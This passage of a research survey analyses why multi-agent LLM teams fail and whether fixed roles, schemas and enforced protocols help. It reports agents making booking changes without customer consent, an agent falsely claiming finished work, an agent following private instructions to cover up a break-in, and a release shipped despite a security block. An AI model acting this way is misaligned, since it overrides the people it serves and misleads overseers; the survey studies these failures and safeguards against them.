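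By the paper's counts, ChatDev and MetaGPT failed in different ways with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. ChatDev's agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of 100 runs, compared with 3 for MetaGPT. But MetaGPT ended too early in 47 runs, compared with 1 for ChatDev. The verification labels total 130 for MetaGPT and 29 for ChatDev. This is the kind of tradeoff described in premise A3, where a stricter procedure removes some failures and adds others.

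This pattern does not establish a general rule about strict procedures. It reversed with CodeLlama-7B, where MetaGPT had slightly fewer verification labels than ChatDev (137 against 161). The systems also differ in their prompts, number of agents and order of work, any of which could affect the results. An agent in one MetaGPT log is called "SimpleCoder", which suggests a smaller team than the five-role company that Hong and colleagues described.

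### What such counts can prove

None of the seven systems had a counterpart with the same model, tools and tasks but no assigned roles. MetaGPT, ChatDev and HyperAgent imitate software teams. The AppWorld team has a supervisor and one specialist per app, and Magentic-One, a system for web and file tasks, has an orchestrator and specialists. OpenManus is a hierarchy. AG2 is a toolkit that could support looser teams, but the mathematics team built with it had two agents with different jobs. A high count of repeated steps could mean that roles cause repetition, that the roles are too weak to prevent it, or that roles have nothing to do with it.

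The shares also depend on which systems the researchers sampled. AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 1,357 of the 1,642 traces, or 83%, while AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus supplied 30 each. A sample with more AppWorld runs would probably show a larger share of early endings, since those runs often stopped too soon. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2023 to early 2025, so the shares describe agent teams of that period.

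A labeled failure did not necessarily affect a run's outcome. Among the MetaGPT runs whose outcomes were known, disobedience to the task appeared in 33.3% of the successful ones and 16.7% of the failed ones. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied the same labels to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems, in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*. With one model, Kimi-K2, over 90% of the successful runs contained repeated steps. Repetition can be reasonable in this work, since an engineer waiting for a service to recover also checks the same measurement several times. Wrong verification was a much better predictor of failure than repetition.

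In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) tested whether correcting an error changes a run's outcome, using seven combinations of system and test. They restored a run to the point just before an error, replaced the faulty step with a correction and let the agents continue. As a control, they continued from the same point with the error left in. On multiple-choice questions, 47.2% of MetaGPT's failed runs succeeded after the correction, compared with 1.0% in the control. For Magentic-One the figures were 7.6% and 2.7%, a difference too small to rule out chance. A strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the corrections and may have included part of the solution. Even so, the method tests whether an error caused a failure, which counting labels can't do.

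MAST also has limits as a measuring instrument. *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed runs, points out that MAST does not identify the agent responsible for a failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators used categories derived from MAST and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.62 on the main category of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with failures that developers had reported on GitHub. About 63% of those failures were of types that MAST does not include, though MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents. If those reports are typical, traces from research systems miss many of the failures that occur in practice, and unclear responsibility may account for a smaller share of failures than MAST suggests.

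### Silent failures in code repair

Most of the failures in MAST are noticed because a task visibly fails. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for silent failures. They gave 150 security-related coding tasks to four multi-agent systems (including MetaGPT, ChatDev and AutoGen) and three single agents. They kept the programs that passed the available functional checks, searched them for security holes with automated tools and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. Of 1,030 valid runs, 170 ended in a confirmed silent failure.

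In one task, a program had to read files that a user named. The Planner divided the work into reading the file and formatting the response, but didn't mention that users should only be able to read files in one safe folder. The Engineer followed the plan, and the Reviewer approved the program after checking that it did everything in the plan. Users could therefore read files outside that folder, even though every agent had performed its role.

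The multi-agent systems produced 115 of the 170 failures. In 87 of those, the flaw began in a plan or a design and then got past a Reviewer. The study can't show what share of flaws Reviewers catch, because it covers only failed runs. If a Reviewer caught a flaw and the team fixed it, the run would not have been included.

Each system attempted 150 tasks, and silent failures occurred in roughly 19% of the multi-agent runs and 12% of the single-agent runs. Part of the gap may come from the extra files that teams produce. MetaGPT and ChatDev wrote unrequested configuration files and build scripts, some of which introduced new vulnerabilities. New vulnerabilities made up 36% of the teams' silent failures and 20% of the single agents'. The raw rates are not directly comparable, though, because a failure counts as silent only if the program passes the functional checks, so a system that writes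 more working code has more opportunities to fail silently.

The teams and the single agents were otherwise alike. In about half the silent failures in each group, the agents left out a protection that the task required. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of hole, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so either a weakness in that model or the choice of tasks could explain the pattern. The study doesn't show how newer models behave.

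### Agents with private information

For *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with newer models such as Opus-5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6. Each agent worked for its own *principal*, the person or organisation it represents, and had documents and tools that the others could not see. The principals shared a goal in some scenarios, such as preparing a legal document, and were rivals in others, such as a buyer and a seller. The researchers identified 20 failure modes. They wanted to learn which failures occur, so they make no claims about how often.

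Lead agents often failed to request information that another agent had. In one legal task, the lead contacted nobody and wrote that the others were "peer specialists with no role in this deliverable". In another, the lead reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although a specialist it could have messaged had it. Leads were much more likely to ask when the task named the documents that each specialist had. A directory of the available agents was often not enough. Separating information creates this problem, but a designer can reduce it by telling each agent what information the others have.

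The agents also checked each other's work too little. No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to test a peer's factual claim, though some repeated a peer's calculations. Independent checks happened only where the rules of the scenario enforced them, for example when a program compared two outputs and rejected a mismatch. This favours using a *gate*, a point where work waits until a program or an agent accepts it, over relying on agents to check each other unprompted.

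Some agents noticed a problem but had no power to act on it. In a software release, a security agent marked a package as malicious and sent the verdict "BLOCK", but the release engineer shipped it anyway because the verdict was not binding. In a simulated break-in, an analyst told the lead that the wrong computer had been isolated and named the right one. The lead, which had private instructions to cover up what had happened, refused to change its decision. The analyst then named the right computer in the text of its report but entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine.

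These agents had more separate information than most teams, and some had reasons to deceive each other, so their failures may be less common among agents with a shared goal. But cooperating agents can also disregard good information. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) tested agents that could consult a stronger model and applied the MAST labels to the failed runs. The two most common failures were wrong verification and ignoring another agent's input. The latter made up only 1.9% of the labels in MAST. Part of the increase comes from adding an advisor, because an agent that never receives advice cannot ignore it.

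### What this means for the two arguments

Studies of failed runs give premise A1 limited support. Some teams fail because no agent is responsible for stopping the work or thinking about security. But the failure modes that most directly concern relations between agents (disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring a peer) make up only 4.25% of the labels in MAST. Many of the others can also happen to an agent working alone. Unclear responsibility may cause some of these, but the labels don't identify causes.

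Premise A2, that fixed roles and typed interfaces remove the overlap, is too strong if the roles are defined only by prompts. ChatDev's product officer made a decision that belonged to the chief executive, and HyperAgent's Navigator did work outside its role. The file-reading program shows the other weakness of A2, because the roles did not overlap but none of them included the missing protection.

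On the other side, premise B1 is that agents outside a role can catch and repair errors made within it. To measure how often this happens, Huang and colleagues had a model look for small errors in 1,828 runs, 1,048 of them from the MAST dataset. The model found 3,044 errors. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%. An orchestrator intervened in 9.8%. Another agent without a managing role repaired the error in only 1.4%, or 42 cases. A further 17.6% spread without repair, and most of the remainder were trivial.

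The 1.4% looks bad for B1, but it would also be expected under B2. If fixed roles take away the information or authority needed for repair, peers will rarely repair anything, however capable they are. Some teams also had only two agents, so there were few peers to step in. The security agent whose "BLOCK" had no force clearly lacked authority, while the agent that insisted on 14 hours had the correct solution available and still got the answer wrong. Each explanation is therefore true of some runs, but we can't tell from the counts which is more common.

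Some examples support premise B3, that designers cannot foresee every case. In one, an agent kept demanding an answer to a problem that had none. These examples don't show whether a free-form team would have coped better. In the silent-failure study, Reviewers also let flaws through in AutoGen, where agents received their roles during the run.

None of these studies can settle A3, the claim that separation causes fewer failures than it prevents, because none compared otherwise identical teams with and without fixed roles.

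## Conflict between agents and what assigned roles remove

According to premise A2, fixed roles and typed interfaces remove overlapping responsibility. But agents can also interfere with each other because their goals differ, and clearer responsibilities may do little to prevent this.

### Shared goals and different goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls these two problems miscoordination and conflict. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. *Conflict* occurs when agents have different goals, such as each wanting a prize only one can win, and end up with an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. Agents on a coding team that works for one user have the same goal because they succeed or fail together, so they should mostly suffer from miscoordination.

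Agents can fail to coordinate however well each one understands the task. Suppose five agents must cover five tasks, and each picks one without communicating. Only 5! = 120 of the 5^5 = 3,125 possible combinations cover every task, so agents that choose at random succeed about 4% of the time. Thinking harder about the tasks doesn't help, because all 120 combinations are equally good. A designer can solve the problem by assigning each agent a different task, and no agent then has a reason to switch. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with the same preferences can also solve such problems by talking. One agent announces what it will do and the others adapt, since none of them gains by lying.

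Assigning jobs doesn't settle every question of this kind, though. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 afterwards. Both were trying to let the vehicle through, but they lacked a common rule.

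Conflict is harder to fix with roles, because giving an agent a job does not change what it is trying to achieve. In the tests by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the lead agent had a clear role but also private instructions to cover up a break-in. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, compare such teams to a standard problem in economics, in which a supervisor depends on specialists who know things the supervisor does not and may have goals of their own. Specialised roles could make this problem worse by giving each agent more private information. Limits on permissions can reduce the damage, but miscoordination is the main problem that fixed roles can address.

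### Cursor's designs for large coding teams

Cursor's engineers tried several ways of organising agents to build a web browser. The fullest account comes from Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

The engineers began with equal agents and a locked task file. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or tried to use it when they were not allowed. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. The engineers then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

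The problems with the lock are weak evidence for assigning roles. Carlini's agents also worked without a manager, but they claimed tasks through separate files instead of one locked file. The avoidance of hard tasks is better evidence because it continued after the engineers removed the lock.

Next, the engineers divided the work among a planner, an executor, workers and a judge. The planner set out what the team should deliver, and the executor was solely responsible for delivering it and gave tasks to the workers. When the executor finished, the judge decided whether to run another cycle. This solved many of the coordination problems, but Lin called the system "too rigid". Each cycle had to wait for its slowest worker, and the planner did all its planning at the start, so an agent heading in the wrong direction could not correct itself until the next cycle.

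The engineers responded by removing the planner and the judge. A single executor planned, explored the code, assigned tasks, reviewed and merged the results, and decided when the work was done. It could change its plan at any time, but it began to pause at random, stop other agents, do the work itself, and say it had finished when it had not. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once.

The final design separates planning from coding again. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. Subplanners are fully responsible for parts of the project and can divide them further. Each worker works alone on its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the task a report, including any concerns, findings and departures from the plan. Planners keep receiving these reports even after they think they are done, and can issue new tasks in response.

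This design fixes who decides and who writes code, but places few limits on what a worker can report. A worker that finds a problem outside its task can tell a planner that has the authority to act on it. The loss of information and authority described in premise B2 is therefore less of a problem here than in ChatDev.

The engineers also removed two checks. One was an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and merged everyone's changes. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, work piled up, and Lin reports that the workers could already resolve merge conflicts themselves. The other was a rule that the code had to be completely correct before every *commit*, a saved change to the project, so a typo could hold up the whole system. Many workers left their assigned tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way, which was the kind of overlap the roles were supposed to prevent.

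After the engineers relaxed the rule, errors kept appearing, but other agents soon fixed them, and the error rate stayed small and steady. The team peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour during a week-long run. Lin suggests having an agent make a final round of repairs before any release. Tolerating errors makes sense for an unfinished browser, where a later commit can repair an earlier one, but it would be a poor policy for agents that send payments or delete records.

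This is a company's own account of its engineering, with no controlled comparison or success rates for the different designs. The engineers also rewrote the prompts as they went, and Lin considers the prompts more important than the models or the software around them, so equal agents might have done better with the later prompts. The sequence is still informative because the engineers first expected advance planning to be too rigid, and added roles only after the looser design failed.

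### Controlled tests without assigned roles

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams whose agents had no assigned roles and decided for themselves what to share and with whom. It split the data for each problem evenly among the agents, so that none could solve it alone. The easiest problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, only require combining one partial result from each agent. In the middle group, agents mainly need results from their neighbours. The hardest problems, such as sorting a list, can require information from every agent. The study covered 30 tasks, teams of 2 to 100 agents, three open-weight models and three ways of communicating, for a total of 1,620 runs.

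The average success rate was 36.9% with DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% with gpt-oss-120b and 8.2% with Qwen3-Next. To find out how much of the failure came from coordination, the researchers also gave all the data to a single agent and calculated

C = 1 − S_k / S_1

Here S_k is the success rate of a team of k agents, and S_1 is that of a single agent on the same amount of data. On the hardest tasks at the ten-agent scale, a single gpt-oss-120b agent succeeded 60% of the time and the team 9%, so C was 0.85, meaning the team's success rate was 85% lower than the single agent's.

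The agents exchanged plenty of messages and had sensible ideas about how to organise themselves. When they had to find the largest number, for example, they sent their results to one agent, which is close to the best arrangement. But in 37.2% of the runs that the researchers classified, agents submitted answers before they had enough information. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. The agents gave different final answers in 29.9% of runs, and in 28.6% they had all the data but calculated wrongly. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

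Roles would probably help with some of these failures. The test required every agent to give the correct answer, so a team with one agent responsible for submitting could not fail through disagreement. Requiring this agent to wait for everyone's data would prevent early answers. Neither measure would correct bad arithmetic, and a central role can create new problems. On the hardest tasks, teams did worse when one agent emerged as leader, because it had to process too much data. Liu and colleagues did not test teams with assigned roles, so their results don't establish whether roles would have fixed the poor coordination. The models they tested also date from 2025.

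*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, November 2026) removed communication almost entirely. It tested agents in nine small games that they had to play together without agreeing on anything beforehand. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

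The light is useful only if both players give it the same meaning. If Bob interprets the signal correctly with probability p and then guesses, the average score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so signalling is better only when p is above 0.75. With an unfamiliar partner, p should be about 0.5, since "on" could equally mean cat or dog. Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each had reasoned that its own reading was the usual one.

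Even two copies of the same model often failed. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents scored zero or less in 53% of these games, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents in 9%. Both models had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Alice and Bob have fixed roles in this game, so it is clear who signals and who guesses. They fail because the roles don't specify what the signal means. Another game has the opposite problem. Two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, so one has to cross first, but it doesn't matter which. Grok failed in 7 of 50 games and GPT-5.2 in 5 of 50.

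Hayler and colleagues then gave both agents a general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, including roles that the players could just as well swap. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice now removed the wall and failures fell to zero. On the bridge, where the agents needed an arbitrary assignment of roles to settle who went first, Grok's failures rose to 15 of 50 as each agent waited for the other.

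Most agent teams can send messages, so these games make coordination unusually hard. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests how much discussion helps, using a classic computer science problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, everyone waits for a second fork and nobody can eat, which is called a *deadlock*. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that acted simultaneously without communicating deadlocked in 90% of runs.

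One remedy was to have agents in even-numbered seats reach for the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats reach for the left. This rule works like a small assigned role, and it eliminated deadlock in 20 runs. Three rounds of discussion before each move also eliminated deadlock, but required four to five times as many model calls. A single round hardly helped, and the deadlock rate was still 86.7%. With enough discussion, the agents could work out for themselves who should do what, so the fixed rule's advantage was mainly that it needed fewer model calls.

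When the philosophers took turns in a fixed order, Gemini stopped deadlocking, but Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 12 of 20 runs. Its agents often waited or reached for unavailable forks, and none put down the fork it was holding.

### Roles that set agents against each other

Roles can also create disagreements. An agent told to find mistakes may keep finding them in work that is already good enough, because rejecting work is how it does its job. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a verifier that repeatedly rejects answers its team's searchers have already found. The extra rounds of revision can turn a success into a failure. In their view, the verifier puts its own goal of accepting only answers beyond doubt ahead of the team's goal.

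When a user gives a team one goal but the role prompts give its agents partly different ones, the resulting problem falls somewhere between miscoordination and conflict. A designer who adds roles to solve a coordination problem may therefore introduce mild conflict.

One experiment by Shen and colleagues bears on the objection, although it does not measure how often verifiers reject good answers. They added a supervisor to a team with five fixed roles. At each handoff, the supervisor could add advice or reject the work and demand another attempt. When an untrained supervisor had to intervene at every handoff, the team's score for matching the reference answers fell from 42.5 to 35.3, and the number of agent turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After they trained the supervisor with reinforcement learning, using the team's final result as the reward, the score rose to 47.8.

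This suggests that a role with the power to reject work can do harm, and that rewarding the agent for the team's success can prevent it. But the training may also have taught the supervisor to recognise good answers, so the improvement doesn't show that conflicting goals were the problem. The models were also small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A more direct test would keep the verifier's model and evidence the same, change only its instructions from "accept only answers beyond doubt" to "help the team reach the right answer", and count how many correct answers it rejected and how many wrong ones it accepted under each.

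Agents with opposing roles may also give in too easily. *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) argues that agents with opposed objectives tend to drift over a long conversation into agreement that satisfies neither side. The superficial verifiers in Cemri and colleagues' study also approved work too readily. An agent assigned the role of critic can therefore be either too stubborn or too agreeable.

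A team whose agents don't conflict can still be unsafe. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), teams with assigned roles and a common goal achieved more of their business goals than a single agent across 12 tasks, but followed their behaviour guidelines less closely.

### How much overlap roles remove

Overlap is common when nobody divides the work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) describes an attempt to merge 747 pairs of code changes that AI agents had proposed independently. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. These figures cover only conflicts in the text of the code, which are the easiest to detect.

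Dividing the work before it starts can prevent such clashes. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares three approaches in nine scripted scenarios. Without coordination, there were 13 merge conflicts. Warning agents about a clash left 12, because the warning arrived after the edit when agents worked simultaneously. A planner that scheduled the edits in advance eliminated all 13. In a real project, however, the planner may not know in advance which files a task will affect.

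A division of work that exists only in messages is much weaker. In an example from *CooperBench* (2026), one coding agent warned another that they were about to add the same section to a file. The second agent added the whole section anyway, including its own incorrect version of the first agent's part. The incorrect version ended up in the final program, which failed its tests. In another example, the software merged two agents' changes without reporting a conflict, but one agent's functions were missing because the other had rewritten that part of the file.

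Giving each agent its own files would prevent both accidents if software enforced the boundaries, but the pieces might still not work together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) tests for code changes that merge cleanly but fail when combined, which can happen when an agent relies on information that another agent's work has made out of date. As with the light, the division of work is clear to the agents, but they have made incompatible assumptions.

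How well a division of work performs also depends on the tasks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents that worked in parallel without knowing about each other succeeded on 51% to 54% of complementary tasks but only 10% to 16% of contradictory ones, depending on the method used to combine their changes. On the contradictory tasks, open-weight models' best result was 28% in parallel, compared with 60% with a single handoff. For tasks like these, the order of work may matter more than who does which part.

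A2 therefore holds only for a fairly narrow kind of overlap. Assigned roles can stop agents from duplicating tasks or editing the same files if the tasks are separable and software enforces the division. They do much less to stop agents from making incompatible assumptions. They can also leave gaps in the work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents may duplicate work or leave parts of it undone when they misjudge what the others know.

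Agents can also divide work clearly without roles fixed before the run. In a simulated game in *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), agents defended an area against intruders. Intruders got through in 32% of episodes when a central commander assigned the targets, 29% when agents acted independently, and 15% when agents divided the targets through an auction with set rules.

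## Typed messages and enforced protocols

Software can enforce a division of work by limiting what agents may send and when. The weakest kind of typed interface checks only the form of each message. A stronger kind also checks whether an action is allowed at that point in the run. The strongest derives each agent's part from a description of the whole team's exchange.

### Message schemas

A *schema* lists the fields a message must contain and the values each field can hold. Suppose the Planner in the counting problem has to send between one and six steps, each no longer than 100 characters. Its message might look like this:

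`{"steps": ["Start from 999", "Subtract the multiples of 5"]}`

Software would accept this message, but it would reject one with seven steps or a friendly paragraph with the same content.

One way to enforce a schema is to put it in the prompt, check the finished message and ask the model to try again if the check fails. Another is *constrained decoding*, in which software turns the schema into a grammar and blocks every token that would break it as the model writes (*ClaimDB*, 2026). But constrained decoding cannot enforce every rule. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, points out that JSON Schema, a standard language for describing such messages, cannot express some checks that compare fields, such as whether a stated count matches the number of items in a list. Software has to check these rules after the model has finished.

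Verma tested the retry method on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. Each run had three stages with separate schemas, and a model could retry each stage up to three times. Between 3.5% and 66.1% of attempts failed, depending on the model, but 948 of 973 runs finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 unfinished runs. It averaged 9.36 attempts per finished run, compared with a minimum of three.

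Some messages were rejected even though their content was fine. In one task, a model wrote the identifier "888_7th_avenue" for an entity whose name was a street address, but the schema required identifiers to begin with a letter. The model could have written "building_888_7th_avenue", but the task did not specify how to adapt such a name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often failed by slightly exceeding length limits, for example with answers of 417 to 500 characters where the limit was 400. When Verma checked the same stored outputs against higher limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%.

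Uninformative error messages also made recovery harder. Haiku wrapped every first attempt in formatting marks, and the checker reported only that it could not read the JSON. Over half of these wrapped messages also broke another rule, usually a length limit. In all 24 unfinished runs, a field was too long on the first attempt and still too long when the retries ran out. In 23 of them, the model received only one error message about the length before its last attempt. More informative messages might have let some of these runs finish, although Verma did not test this.

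Strict formats can also lower the quality of the work. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model may need to write out partial calculations, which a rigid schema can force into unsuitable fields. The worrying result is an output with a "wrong answer, valid schema". The instruction to use a format may cause more of the loss than blocking tokens that violate the schema. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports only a small gap between constrained and unconstrained decoding under the same prompt, and *Constrained Decoding* (2026) traces the loss to the instruction to reason in JSON. A designer can let the model reason in ordinary text and apply the schema only to its final message.

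### Valid messages with wrong content

A schema guarantees the form of a message but not its truth. If the Executor's answer must be a whole number, the software accepts 658 even when the right answer is 686. A message can also fill every required field and still leave out something the next agent needs.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether models' messages matched a schema and whether the values in them were correct. It tested 21 models on extracting facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4's messages matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right. In one typical error, the source supported "country music artist" and the model wrote "American country music artist". The true error rate was probably lower, because the strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong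 if the reference answer was "American".

Stricter tool descriptions can have a similarly limited effect. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested an agent on diagnosing software faults, with its tools described in prose, as schemas, or as schemas with detailed error messages. All three versions contained the same information about the tools. With schemas, the average number of invalid tool calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the number of valid calls that did nothing useful rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Together, the two kinds of bad call rose from 6.3 to 6.8 per run. The detailed error messages made no difference to either number.

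The pilot shows that format errors can fall without any improvement in results, since the agent completed none of the tasks in any version. Its model had only 0.5 billion parameters and was probably too weak for the work, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help a capable agent succeed.

Software can catch some false content if it has something to compare the message with. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a checker that compares each handoff with a contract. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applied a 40% discount when the contract allowed only 10%. The message was well formed and its arithmetic was consistent, but the checker stopped it before the next agent could issue the invoice. A false statement that breaks no rule in the contract would still get through.

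### State machines

A well-formed message can come at the wrong time. For example, a refund request may have the right customer number and amount but arrive before anyone has checked the customer's identity. A *state machine* prevents this by listing the possible stages of a job, called states, and the actions allowed in each.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that uses a state machine to control which tools an agent has at each moment. In one example, an agent that handles refunds starts with only an identity check. If the customer passes, the agent can propose a refund. Otherwise, the session ends. Only a person can then approve or reject the proposed refund.

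Sikaroudi defines a protocol as

P = (S, A, s_0, F, δ)

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, s_0 is the starting state and F is the set of final states. The rule δ(s, a) gives the states that action a can lead to from state s. The actions allowed in s are those for which δ(s, a) is defined. On each turn, the software offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state. If the model calls any other tool, the model receives an error and the tool does not run.

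Before an agent can start, the library checks that every state can be reached from the starting state and has a path to a final state. The refund agent therefore always has a legal way to finish, but it may still not finish if the model stops early or the person never answers.

The library also checks agents that programmers build by extending existing ones. If someone adds an "instant refund" tool that goes straight to the final state, the library rejects the new agent and lists the steps the tool skips. This prevents a later change from removing a safeguard without anyone noticing.

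### A test with impatient customers

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a test suite in which one model plays a customer and another serves as the agent. Before changing a booking, the agent had to describe the change and get an explicit "yes". The standard agent had this rule in its prompt and could use all its tools at any time. The Concordat agent had two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*, and could use the tools that change bookings only when it was in *confirmed*. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved it to *confirmed*, and any other customer message moved it back to *chatting*.

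With cooperative customers, both agents completed 44 of the 50 tasks using Claude Haiku 5.5, and the standard agent never broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to be impatient. When the agent first asked them to confirm a change, they were to push back with something like "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

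| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Runs with a change made without consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

In one task, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights but refused to confirm. The standard agent created a booking the customer never requested, then changed the original one and failed the task. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear yes, described the change again, got the yes and made the right change.

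The differences in task completion were not statistically significant with either model (p = 0.80 for gpt-4.1 and p = 0.17 for Haiku), but the samples were too small to rule out a modest loss. In 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent completed, the Concordat agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human. Before the gpt-4.1 test, Sikaroudi added instructions that pushback was not a reason to transfer a customer. The Concordat agent then transferred 7 customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. Because the model also changed, we can't tell how much the instructions helped.

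The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because the gate and the score use the same definition of consent. The Concordat agent could change a booking only if the customer's last message contained a "yes", and the score counted a change as a violation only if that message didn't contain one. The standard agent's violation rate is more informative. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

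The keyword test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Because a yes unlocks every tool that changes bookings, the agent could make a different change from the one the customer approved. Sikaroudi recommends a confirmation button for real use. Linking each press to one specific change would prevent the agent from making a different one.

The usual scoring missed many of the violations. In the first Haiku run with impatient customers, the standard agent made unapproved changes in 13 tasks but received full marks in 8 because the bookings ended up as expected. An experiment that counts only completed tasks would therefore miss much of the benefit of enforcement.

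Concordat can divide a budget when one agent hands work to another, but the airline test used a single agent. The test supports enforcing a limit in software instead of stating it in a prompt. It provides no evidence about whether enforced roles help several agents work together.

### Protocols for a whole team

Each agent in a team can follow its own state machine correctly and still get stuck. If the Planner waits for a critique before sending its plan, and the Reviewer waits for the plan before writing a critique, neither can continue.

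Programming-language researchers developed *session types* to prevent such mismatches. A session type describes one side of a conversation, such as "send an integer, receive a boolean, end", and the other side must do the reverse. Versions for larger groups start with one global protocol and derive each participant's part from it.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) applies the same idea to language-model agents. A *message sequence chart* is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and arrows for the messages between them. The designer describes the team's whole exchange in a small programming language based on these charts, and software called ZipperGen derives a local program for each agent.

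In one example, a Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the plan goes to a human Reviewer, who sends a critique to an Orchestrator. Either way, the Planner also sends the plan to an Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator then writes a final summary.

The Executor's local program is simple: receive the plan, carry it out and send the result. The Orchestrator has a harder job, because it can't tell from the result alone whether a critique is still on its way. ZipperGen solves this by making the Planner send an extra message that announces its decision. The Orchestrator's program becomes:

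1. Receive the Planner's decision about review.
2. If there is a review, wait for the critique.
3. Receive the result from the Executor.
4. Write the summary.

ZipperGen adds such messages automatically wherever one agent's decision affects what others should do. Some session-type systems instead require agents not involved in a decision to behave consistently whatever the outcome, so they reject protocols that ZipperGen can handle.

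Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs cannot deadlock, and they checked the proof by computer. If ⟦D⟧_pref is the set of partial runs that the programs D can produce, and ⟦D⟧ is the set of complete runs, then

for every M in ⟦D⟧_pref, there is an M′ in ⟦D⟧ that continues M

In other words, the team can still finish from any point it reaches. The theorem holds for every workflow in the language whose message types match, so the designer doesn't need a separate proof for each team. But it assumes that loops eventually end, and it doesn't cover model calls that never return. It also treats each agent's work as a black box, so a plan can have the right type and still be wrong.

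The protocol can guarantee that an action happens only after a human has approved it, but only if the designer includes that requirement. In the example above, the critique goes only to the Orchestrator, so the Executor may finish before the Reviewer has read the plan. The review can change the summary but cannot stop a harmful action. A team can therefore be free of deadlock and still have a poor safeguard.

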